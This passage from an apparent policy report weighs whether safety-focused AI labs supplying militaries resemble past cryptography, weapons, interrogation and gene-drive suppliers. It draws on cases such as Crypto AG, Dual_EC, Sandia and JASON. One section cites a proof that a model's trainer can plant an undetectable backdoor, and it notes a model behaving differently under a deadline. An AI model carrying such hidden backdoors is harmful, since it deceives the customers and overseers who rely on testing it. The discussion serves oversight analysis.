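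Most of the staff did not know who owned the company. Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen, Hans Bühler, in 1992 and held him for nine months while interrogators questioned him about rigged machines. He knew nothing about the rigging. Engineers who noticed weaknesses and tried to fix them met resistance from managers.

Customers could have bought encryption machines from other companies, and the Soviet Union and China never bought from Crypto. But other companies could not have replaced Crypto for the CIA, which needed a supplier that it could control and that foreign governments would trust. According to the Post, Crypto even ran smear campaigns against its rivals. The operation produced intelligence that may have saved some lives, but customers who paid to keep their messages secret got machines that helped the CIA read them.

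Crypto AG is an extreme case, because the agencies owned the supplier. Nothing comparable has come out about any AI lab. But the case does show that a company's reputation for independence can be valuable to an intelligence agency, and that most employees may be unable to notice when the company no longer deserves it.

### Rogaway's challenge to cryptographers

Snowden's leaks led some cryptographers to question their field's priorities. Rogaway (2015), in *The Moral Character of Cryptographic Work*, argued that cryptography "rearranges power" because it determines who can do what, and is therefore political whether or not cryptographers intend it to be. He blamed cryptographers, who had treated their work as a set of puzzles, for the field's failure to protect ordinary people from mass surveillance. Papers We Love's summary of the essay lists remedies that include secure messaging, choosing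 research topics for their social value and scrutinizing military funding.

If another company would do the agency's work just as well, a skilled researcher who takes the job changes little there and has less time for work that nobody else is doing. The replacement argument can therefore also be a reason to do something else. This reason is weaker for a large company, which can hire more people, than for a single researcher.

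A reply on a computer science blog, *On Phillip Rogaway's The Moral Character of Cryptographic Work* (2016), largely agreed with Rogaway but asked whether he had blamed the right people. It suggested that computer security as a whole might have failed, or that good cryptographic research might exist but not be used. One commenter answered that little of the research was usable, because academics had focused on abstract problems while telling funders and the press that they were solving urgent ones.

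### What carries over to AI models

The replacement argument was weakest when the agency needed the company's reputation. Other engineers could have written a random number generator or built a cipher machine, but they could not have supplied RSA's or Crypto's reputation. A safety-focused lab should therefore ask whether a customer wants its model or its reputation. In 2026 the Pentagon seems to have wanted mostly the models, judging by its deal with Reflection.

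Military AI also endangers different people. Clipper, Dual_EC and Crypto's machines exposed the people who used them. A military that uses Claude or ChatGPT depends on the model, so it has a strong reason to want it to work. George gave the same reason for strengthening DES, which American banks and the government were going to use. The people most at risk from military AI are those the customer watches or attacks, and they can't protect themselves by choosing another product.

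The largest difference is in what outsiders can check.

| Product | What outsiders could examine | What they found | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| DES | The full design, but not the reasons for it | The key was too short | Before adoption in 1977 |
| Clipper | Working chips, but not the cipher inside | A way around the escrow | One year after the announcement |
| Dual_EC | The full design, but not how its authors chose the points | A possible back door | 14 months after the standard |
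| Crypto AG's machines | The machines, but not the company's ownership | Firm evidence of rigging by secret owners | 50 years after the purchase |

Outsiders found problems sooner when they could study the product itself. They also had a clear standard to test it against, because anyone can calculate how many possible values a 56-bit key has, and that number is the same wherever the key is used. There is no equivalent number for a language model, whose behavior can change with the circumstances. GPT-5.2, for example, behaved very differently in war games with and without a deadline. Researchers could discover this only because they had access to the commercial model, and they can't run the same test on Claude Gov.

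Even full access might not be enough to find a back door. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that whoever trains a machine learning classifier can plant a back door that no practical test of its answers will reveal. As with Dual_EC, only someone with the secret key can use it. Nobody has shown that a lab has done this to a military customer, but the result means that testing can give only limited reassurance.

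A mathematician could find the flaw in Dual_EC without knowing any secrets about the NSA's operations. But even a perfect test of an AI model would not reveal how the military uses it. To find out whether a model contributed to a wrongful strike, an investigator needs the prompts, the target list and the records of who approved the strike, which are usually classified.

Legislators can examine some of this on the public's behalf. For its study of DES, the Senate committee's staff interviewed officials and engineers and read more than 200 pages of documents, some of them secret, before publishing a short summary. The summary reported that the NSA had convinced IBM "that a reduced key size was sufficient", but did not mention that the agency had wanted 48 bits.

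## What happened when scientists worked on weapons and interrogation

Scientists have also made the careful supplier's argument about themselves, reasoning that a weapons program will do less harm if conscientious people work in it. Five cases, from the atomic bomb to military funding for genetics, give some idea of what such people can achieve.

### The Manhattan Project

Many physicists joined the American atomic bomb project during the Second World War because they feared that Germany would build the bomb first. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) called this fear "the main motivation" for the scientists' initiative. This was the replacement argument applied to an exceptionally bad rival. The fear was reasonable but mistaken, since Germany never came close to building a bomb.

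Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, arrived at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, in January 1944. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalled that two months later General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, said over dinner that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, then America's allies. By the end of the year it was evident that the Germans had given up on building a bomb. Rotblat asked to leave and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, describes him as the only scientist to leave the project for moral reasons.

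Rotblat's account may be too simple. In *The physicist who fought war and cancer* (2025), his biographer Brown calls the circumstances "far more complicated" than Rotblat made them sound, though "no less noble". According to *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013), papers he left behind are inconsistent with parts of his story. Nobody disputes that he left before the bomb was finished.

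Some of Rotblat's colleagues told him they stayed to find out whether the theory worked, and others because they thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. A few agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. He thought most of the scientists had no moral scruples about the work. His departure deprived the project of one physicist but had little chance of changing his colleagues' minds, because the intelligence chief at Los Alamos forbade him to discuss his reason. He and his superior, James Chadwick, agreed to say that he was worried about his wife in Poland.

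Other scientists stayed and tried to influence how the government used the bomb. In June 1945, James Franck and six colleagues at the project's Chicago laboratory proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. They warned that a surprise attack on Japan could destroy the trust needed for an agreement to control nuclear weapons. Without an agreement, they expected an arms race to begin no later than "the morning after our first demonstration". They thought other countries might need three or four years to overcome America's head start. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

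Franck took the report to Washington on June 12. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), an aide to Secretary of War Henry Stimson falsely told him that Stimson was away, and it is uncertain whether Stimson ever saw the report. An official committee had already recommended using the bomb without warning. Arthur Compton, a senior scientist on the project, attached a note complaining that Franck's group had not considered the lives that using the bomb would probably save. The group had mentioned saving American lives, but thought the loss of trust might outweigh that benefit.

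The government also had scientists who agreed with it. On June 16, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) wrote in *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee* that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". The four signatories, who included Los Alamos director Robert Oppenheimer, added that scientists had no special competence in political and military problems. A customer with several expert advisers can choose the advice it prefers. A later petition against using the bomb collected 136 signatures at two of the project's sites, but neither Stimson nor President Truman saw it before the attack on Hiroshima.

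By then the scientists had little work left to withhold. The first test came five weeks after Franck's report, so even a mass resignation would probably not have prevented the bomb's use. The project had depended on them much more in 1943, but most of them were then too afraid of a German bomb to threaten to leave.

### Sandia's campaign for safer bombs

Sandia National Laboratories designs the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons, including the electrical systems that set them off. Early bombs were fairly safe in a crash because crews kept the nuclear core separate until shortly before use. In the late 1950s, designers began sealing the core inside, so preventing an accidental explosion depended on switches.

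Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident* describes how close those switches came to failing. In January 1961, a B-52 bomber broke apart over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and the breakup and fall damaged or activated three of the four safety mechanisms on one of its hydrogen bombs. The bomb didn't explode only because the fourth, a low-voltage switch, was still set to "safe". A stray current from a damaged airplane could turn on that kind of switch.

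In 1968 the Pentagon set a standard that a weapon in an accident must have no more than a one-in-a-million chance of a nuclear explosion. There had been too few accidents to show that a bomb met it. In *Command and Control* (2013), the journalist Eric Schlosser reports that 23 weapons had been directly exposed to fire without detonating. Under the statistical rule for error-free trials, which also applies to language models, that record is consistent with a risk as high as about one in eight. Sandia's engineers could not test a million bombs in fires, so they designed a system whose behavior in a fire they could predict.

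The system has three parts. A barrier around the parts that can set off the bomb keeps out electrical energy. The way through the barrier is a "strong link", a mechanical switch that responds only to a signal an accident is very unlikely to produce. The signal is typically a sequence of 24 long and short pulses, which a random sequence would match about once in 17 million tries. The third part is a "weak link", an essential component that heat or damage easily destroys. It is meant to fail before the barrier or the strong link does, so a bomb in a burning airplane should stop working before the fire can set it off.

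Bob Peurifoy became Sandia's director of weapon development in September 1973 and soon concluded that the older bombs carried by aircraft were a serious risk. According to an insider's account, *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens 2001), his allies asked Sandia's top managers in February 1974 to support refitting the bombs. Two vice presidents argued that this would imply Sandia had been imperfect, that new weapons would eventually replace the old ones, and that the money would be better spent on research. The vice presidents prevailed, so managers at the supplier were the first to block the safety campaign.

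Peurifoy and his vice president, Glenn Fowler, then went to the government. In November 1974, Fowler wrote a letter recommending that it retire or refit seven types of weapon over the next decade and replace four more. Until then, he wanted the older weapons kept off bombers on alert unless the mission was absolutely necessary. Stevens describes the response as "mostly delaying actions", in the form of demands for detailed studies.

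Sandia's engineers kept pressing their case, using circuit boards they had burned and crushed to show that heat could char an insulator until it conducted electricity, or melt solder so that it reconnected a broken circuit. Two senior officials reacted so angrily to an early briefing that, in Stevens's words, "their comments defied reason". He estimated that about 2,200 people had attended such briefings by mid-1985, about 800 of them from outside Sandia.

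Peurifoy had more success with new weapons. According to Schlosser, Peurifoy refused to sign the release for any new bomb or warhead without the safety devices, and the military could not add a weapon to its stockpile without his approval. The first bomb with the full system entered service in 1976 according to Peurifoy, or 1977 according to Sandia National Laboratories. Peurifoy's notes suggest that the Air Force accepted the devices as long as it did not have to pay for them, modify its aircraft or give crews extra tasks.

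Dealing with the older weapons took much longer. In 1980 a B-52 carrying nuclear missiles caught fire in North Dakota, and the wind happened to blow the flames away from the weapons. The problem was still unresolved in 1989, when Peurifoy briefed a visiting senator, John Glenn, who took it to the energy secretary. Newspaper articles and congressional hearings followed, and in June 1990 the defense secretary took the missile that most worried Sandia off bombers on alert. Drell, Foster and Townes (1990), in *Nuclear Warhead Safety*, then reviewed the stockpile for Congress and recommended the new safety features throughout. Los Alamos Study Group's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* later judged that most of the panel's concerns had been resolved, partly by retiring weapons.

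More than 15 years passed between Fowler's letter and the missile's removal. If an older bomb had a one-in-1,000 chance of a nuclear explosion in a serious accident, 30 such accidents would carry a 3% chance of at least one explosion, compared with 0.003% for bombs that met the 1968 standard. The real figure for the older bombs is unknown, and none ever caused an accidental nuclear explosion, so nobody can count the disasters Peurifoy prevented. Much of the story also comes from him and his colleagues.

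It is still the strongest example in favor of the careful supplier. For accidental explosions, the share of harm caused by the product's own behavior (m in the earlier formula) is close to 1, because the electrical system largely determines whether a plane crash becomes a nuclear disaster. But the devices don't reduce the harm from a deliberate nuclear attack, which the bomb's designers could not prevent.

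### JASON and the war in Vietnam

JASON is a group of academic scientists who advise the US government on military problems, mostly during the summer. According to The National Interest's *In 1966, the Pentagon Studied Whether Nuking Vietnam Would Win the War*, the Pentagon listened to its members, and they could choose what to study. In the spring of 1966, the physicist Freeman Dyson heard a senior Pentagon official suggest that it might be good to "toss in a nuke from time to time". The Los Angeles Times' *A Bad Idea in Vietnam, an Even Worse Idea Today* reports that the remark appalled Dyson and three other members, who decided to study the idea systematically.

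The result was *Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia*, a secret March 1967 report by Dyson, Gomer and colleagues. They avoided moral arguments and evaluated the military consequences of using nuclear weapons. They also considered what would happen if the other side used them against American forces, for example at the crowded harbor at Da Nang. They concluded that American use of the weapons would bring "no military advantage commensurate with its political cost", according to Kucia's *U.S. Scientists Studied, Rejected Nukes in Vietnam*. Nautilus Institute's *Key Quotes from Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia* includes their judgment that the political effects would be "uniformly bad and could be catastrophic".

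The United States did not use nuclear weapons in Vietnam, but there is no public evidence that the study was the reason. Presidents had many other reasons for restraint, including the danger of war with China or the Soviet Union. The study probably gave opponents of nuclear use a better argument, but the Pentagon could ignore it without consequence because the scientists had not threatened to leave.

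JASON's other contribution that summer had a much clearer effect. Its members and a group of Boston-area scientists proposed a barrier of electronic sensors to detect troops and trucks moving from North Vietnam to the south. Dyson later attributed the work to the Boston group, sometimes called JASON East. Many of the scientists hoped the barrier would replace the bombing of North Vietnam, which they thought was failing.

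The Pentagon built the system but did not stop the bombing. From late 1967, aircraft dropped thousands of sensors along the supply routes in Laos. The sensors sent signals to a computer center in Thailand, where analysts estimated the trucks' locations and directed planes to bomb them. When President Johnson ended the bombing of North Vietnam in late 1968, many of the planes moved to Laos, and the sensors helped direct them. The historian Paul Edwards wrote in *The Closed World* (1996) that the Air Force claimed to have destroyed more trucks than the US embassy believed North Vietnam had.

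George Kistiakowsky, a chemist who had led the Boston group, stopped advising the Pentagon in early 1968 to protest the war. By then the military had the design and did not need him. The scientists had assumed that a less harmful method would replace a more harmful one. Nothing in their arrangement with the Pentagon required this, so their work added to its options instead.

### Psychologists and interrogation

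After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Pentagon brought psychologists and psychiatrists into interrogations at Guantánamo Bay. Two other psychologists designed the CIA's separate program, which included waterboarding. Defenders of the military work argued that psychologists could stop interrogators from drifting into abuse. Army guidance described the psychologists' job as helping to keep interrogations "safe, legal, ethical and effective".

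In 2005, a task force of the American Psychological Association (APA), the main professional organization for psychologists in the United States, condemned torture but endorsed psychologists advising interrogators. It left the practical limits of that role vague. Six of the task force's nine voting members worked for, or had close ties to, the armed forces or intelligence agencies.

In 2014 the APA hired David Hoffman, a former federal prosecutor, to investigate. In his report, published in July 2015, he found that APA officials had colluded with Pentagon officials to keep the ethical guidelines from restricting the military more than its own rules already did. He concluded that their main motive was to "curry favor" with the Pentagon, a major employer of psychologists. He found no evidence that the APA officials knew of a program of abusive interrogation at the time, but they had strong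 reasons to suspect abuse and deliberately avoided asking.

Several people whom Hoffman criticized, including the APA's former ethics director and retired Army psychologists, sued for defamation. They argued that he had ignored Pentagon policies that already prohibited abuse. Those policies are relevant to whether psychologists made interrogations worse after 2005. They are weaker support for the APA's claim to be an independent check, because a professional code adds nothing if it only repeats the customer's rules.

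Events at Guantánamo in 2002 support both sides of the argument. A psychiatrist and a psychologist advising interrogators there drafted a list of harsh techniques under pressure from their superiors, according to a 2008 investigation by the Senate Armed Services Committee. The two also warned that the techniques could cause lasting harm. Officers used the list in a formal request to the Pentagon, and Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld approved most of what they asked for. Michael Gelles, the chief psychologist of the Naval Criminal Investigative Service, was alarmed by records of one interrogation and told his superiors, who took the matter to the Navy's general counsel, Alberto Mora. Mora's objections led Rumsfeld to withdraw the approval in January 2003. Three months later, Rumsfeld approved a narrower list.

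Gelles therefore achieved something by being inside the system. Unlike the advisers who drafted the list, he did not answer to the officers running the interrogations, and he could reach a senior lawyer who was willing to threaten to put his objections in writing.

The case also provides some evidence about whether others step in when one group refuses the work. In 2006 the American Psychiatric Association barred its members from taking part directly in interrogations. The Pentagon responded by saying it would favor psychologists, so the work went to another profession. In August 2015, a month after Hoffman's report, the American Psychological Association's council voted 157 to 1 to bar psychologists as well, and the Pentagon then sharply cut back their role at Guantánamo. With both professions refusing, it had no obvious substitute, although by then it was also questioning far fewer prisoners.

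### Gene drives and DARPA

Most genes have a 50% chance of passing from a parent to each of its offspring. A gene drive raises those odds by copying itself onto the matching chromosome, usually with the gene-editing tool CRISPR. If the copying always works and the drive does no harm to its carriers, a share p of gene copies in one generation becomes

1 − (1 − p)²

in the next. A drive that starts in 1% of gene copies would reach 99% in nine generations. Scientists might use one to stop mosquitoes from carrying malaria, but an accidental or hostile release could change a wild species across national borders.

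In 2017 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced $65 million over four years for seven teams in a program called Safe Genes, which aimed to control, block or reverse gene editing. One recipient was Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who had helped propose CRISPR gene drives in 2014 and publicly warned about their dangers from the start.

Esvelt's team worked on a "daisy drive", which is designed to stop spreading on its own. It splits the drive into a chain of parts, each of which makes the next one spread. Nothing makes the first part spread, so natural inheritance gradually dilutes it and the later parts lose their advantage in turn. Other teams identified chemicals that switch off CRISPR and built a drive for disease-carrying mosquitoes, with two essential components kept separate to limit its spread. The program helped develop the daisy drive, but Esvelt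 had described the idea before DARPA funded him.

Critics objected that the money came from the military. In December 2017, activists released more than a thousand emails obtained through public records requests, and The Guardian reported that DARPA had become perhaps the world's largest funder of gene drive research. Jim Thomas of the ETC Group, which campaigns on new technologies, argued that altering or eliminating whole populations could serve military purposes as well as peaceful ones. He thought military funding might conflict with a 1977 treaty against hostile changes to the environment. DARPA replied that it needed to understand the technology to defend against its misuse.

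There is no public evidence that the program led to a weapon. The teams published much of their work, so other scientists can check whether a control method works, and anyone can use it, including governments that distrust the United States. Publishing also gives information to people who want to build a drive. The critics also worry that a military that has funded the leading researchers will later find it easier to recruit them for something else.

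### Which conditions went with success

The table divides JASON's work in two because the results were so different.

| Case | Could the insiders see the use? | Could they leave at a cost to the customer? | Did outsiders check them? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | They knew the weapon but had little part in planning its use | Early on, but hardly at all by June 1945 | No | The decision did not change |
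| Sandia | Partly, through accident records and tests | They could withhold approval of new weapons | Yes, but mostly after 1988 | Safer new weapons within a few years, and old ones off alert after more than 15 |
| JASON's nuclear study | They could study the proposals | No | Not for decades | No nuclear use, but the study's influence is unknown |
| JASON's sensor barrier | Little, once the military had the design | No | Partly, through Congress and the press | More targets for bombing |
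| American Psychological Association | Some members could, but officials avoided asking | Yes, once psychiatrists had also refused | Ten years later | Loose rules, then a ban |
| Safe Genes | Yes in the laboratory, but not any later military use | Probably not much, with seven teams | Yes, through publication and records requests | Tools for limiting gene drives |

Sandia and Safe Genes produced the clearest safety gains. In both cases, scientists were working on a fault in the technology itself, which they could demonstrate in a laboratory, and the customer did not want a bomb to explode on its own runway or a gene drive to escape. By contrast, Franck's group and the designers of the barrier disagreed with the government about how to use something that worked.

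The power to refuse made a large difference at Sandia. Peurifoy improved new weapons within a few years because they needed his signature, but he could only argue for changes to the old ones. An AI lab also has some power over future versions of its model, but less than Peurifoy had over new weapons, because no rival laboratory was ready to approve the same bombs without the safety devices.

Outside scrutiny often achieved quickly what insiders had failed to achieve for years. Sandia's engineers had been giving briefings for 14 years when Glenn visited, and the missile was off alert about a year later. The APA changed its rules within a month of Hoffman's report, after a decade of protest by some of its members. But the outsiders needed the insiders' evidence. Glenn could act after a half-hour briefing only because Sandia had spent years collecting the evidence behind it.

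Five cases are too few to establish any of this firmly. Three yes-or-no conditions can combine in eight ways, more than the number of cases, so some pattern was almost certain to appear. This report includes these cases because they are well known, and they became known through memoirs, leaks, lawsuits and official inquiries. Historians would find little trace of an engineer who quietly fixed a dangerous fault without resistance, or of an adviser whose harmful work is still secret.
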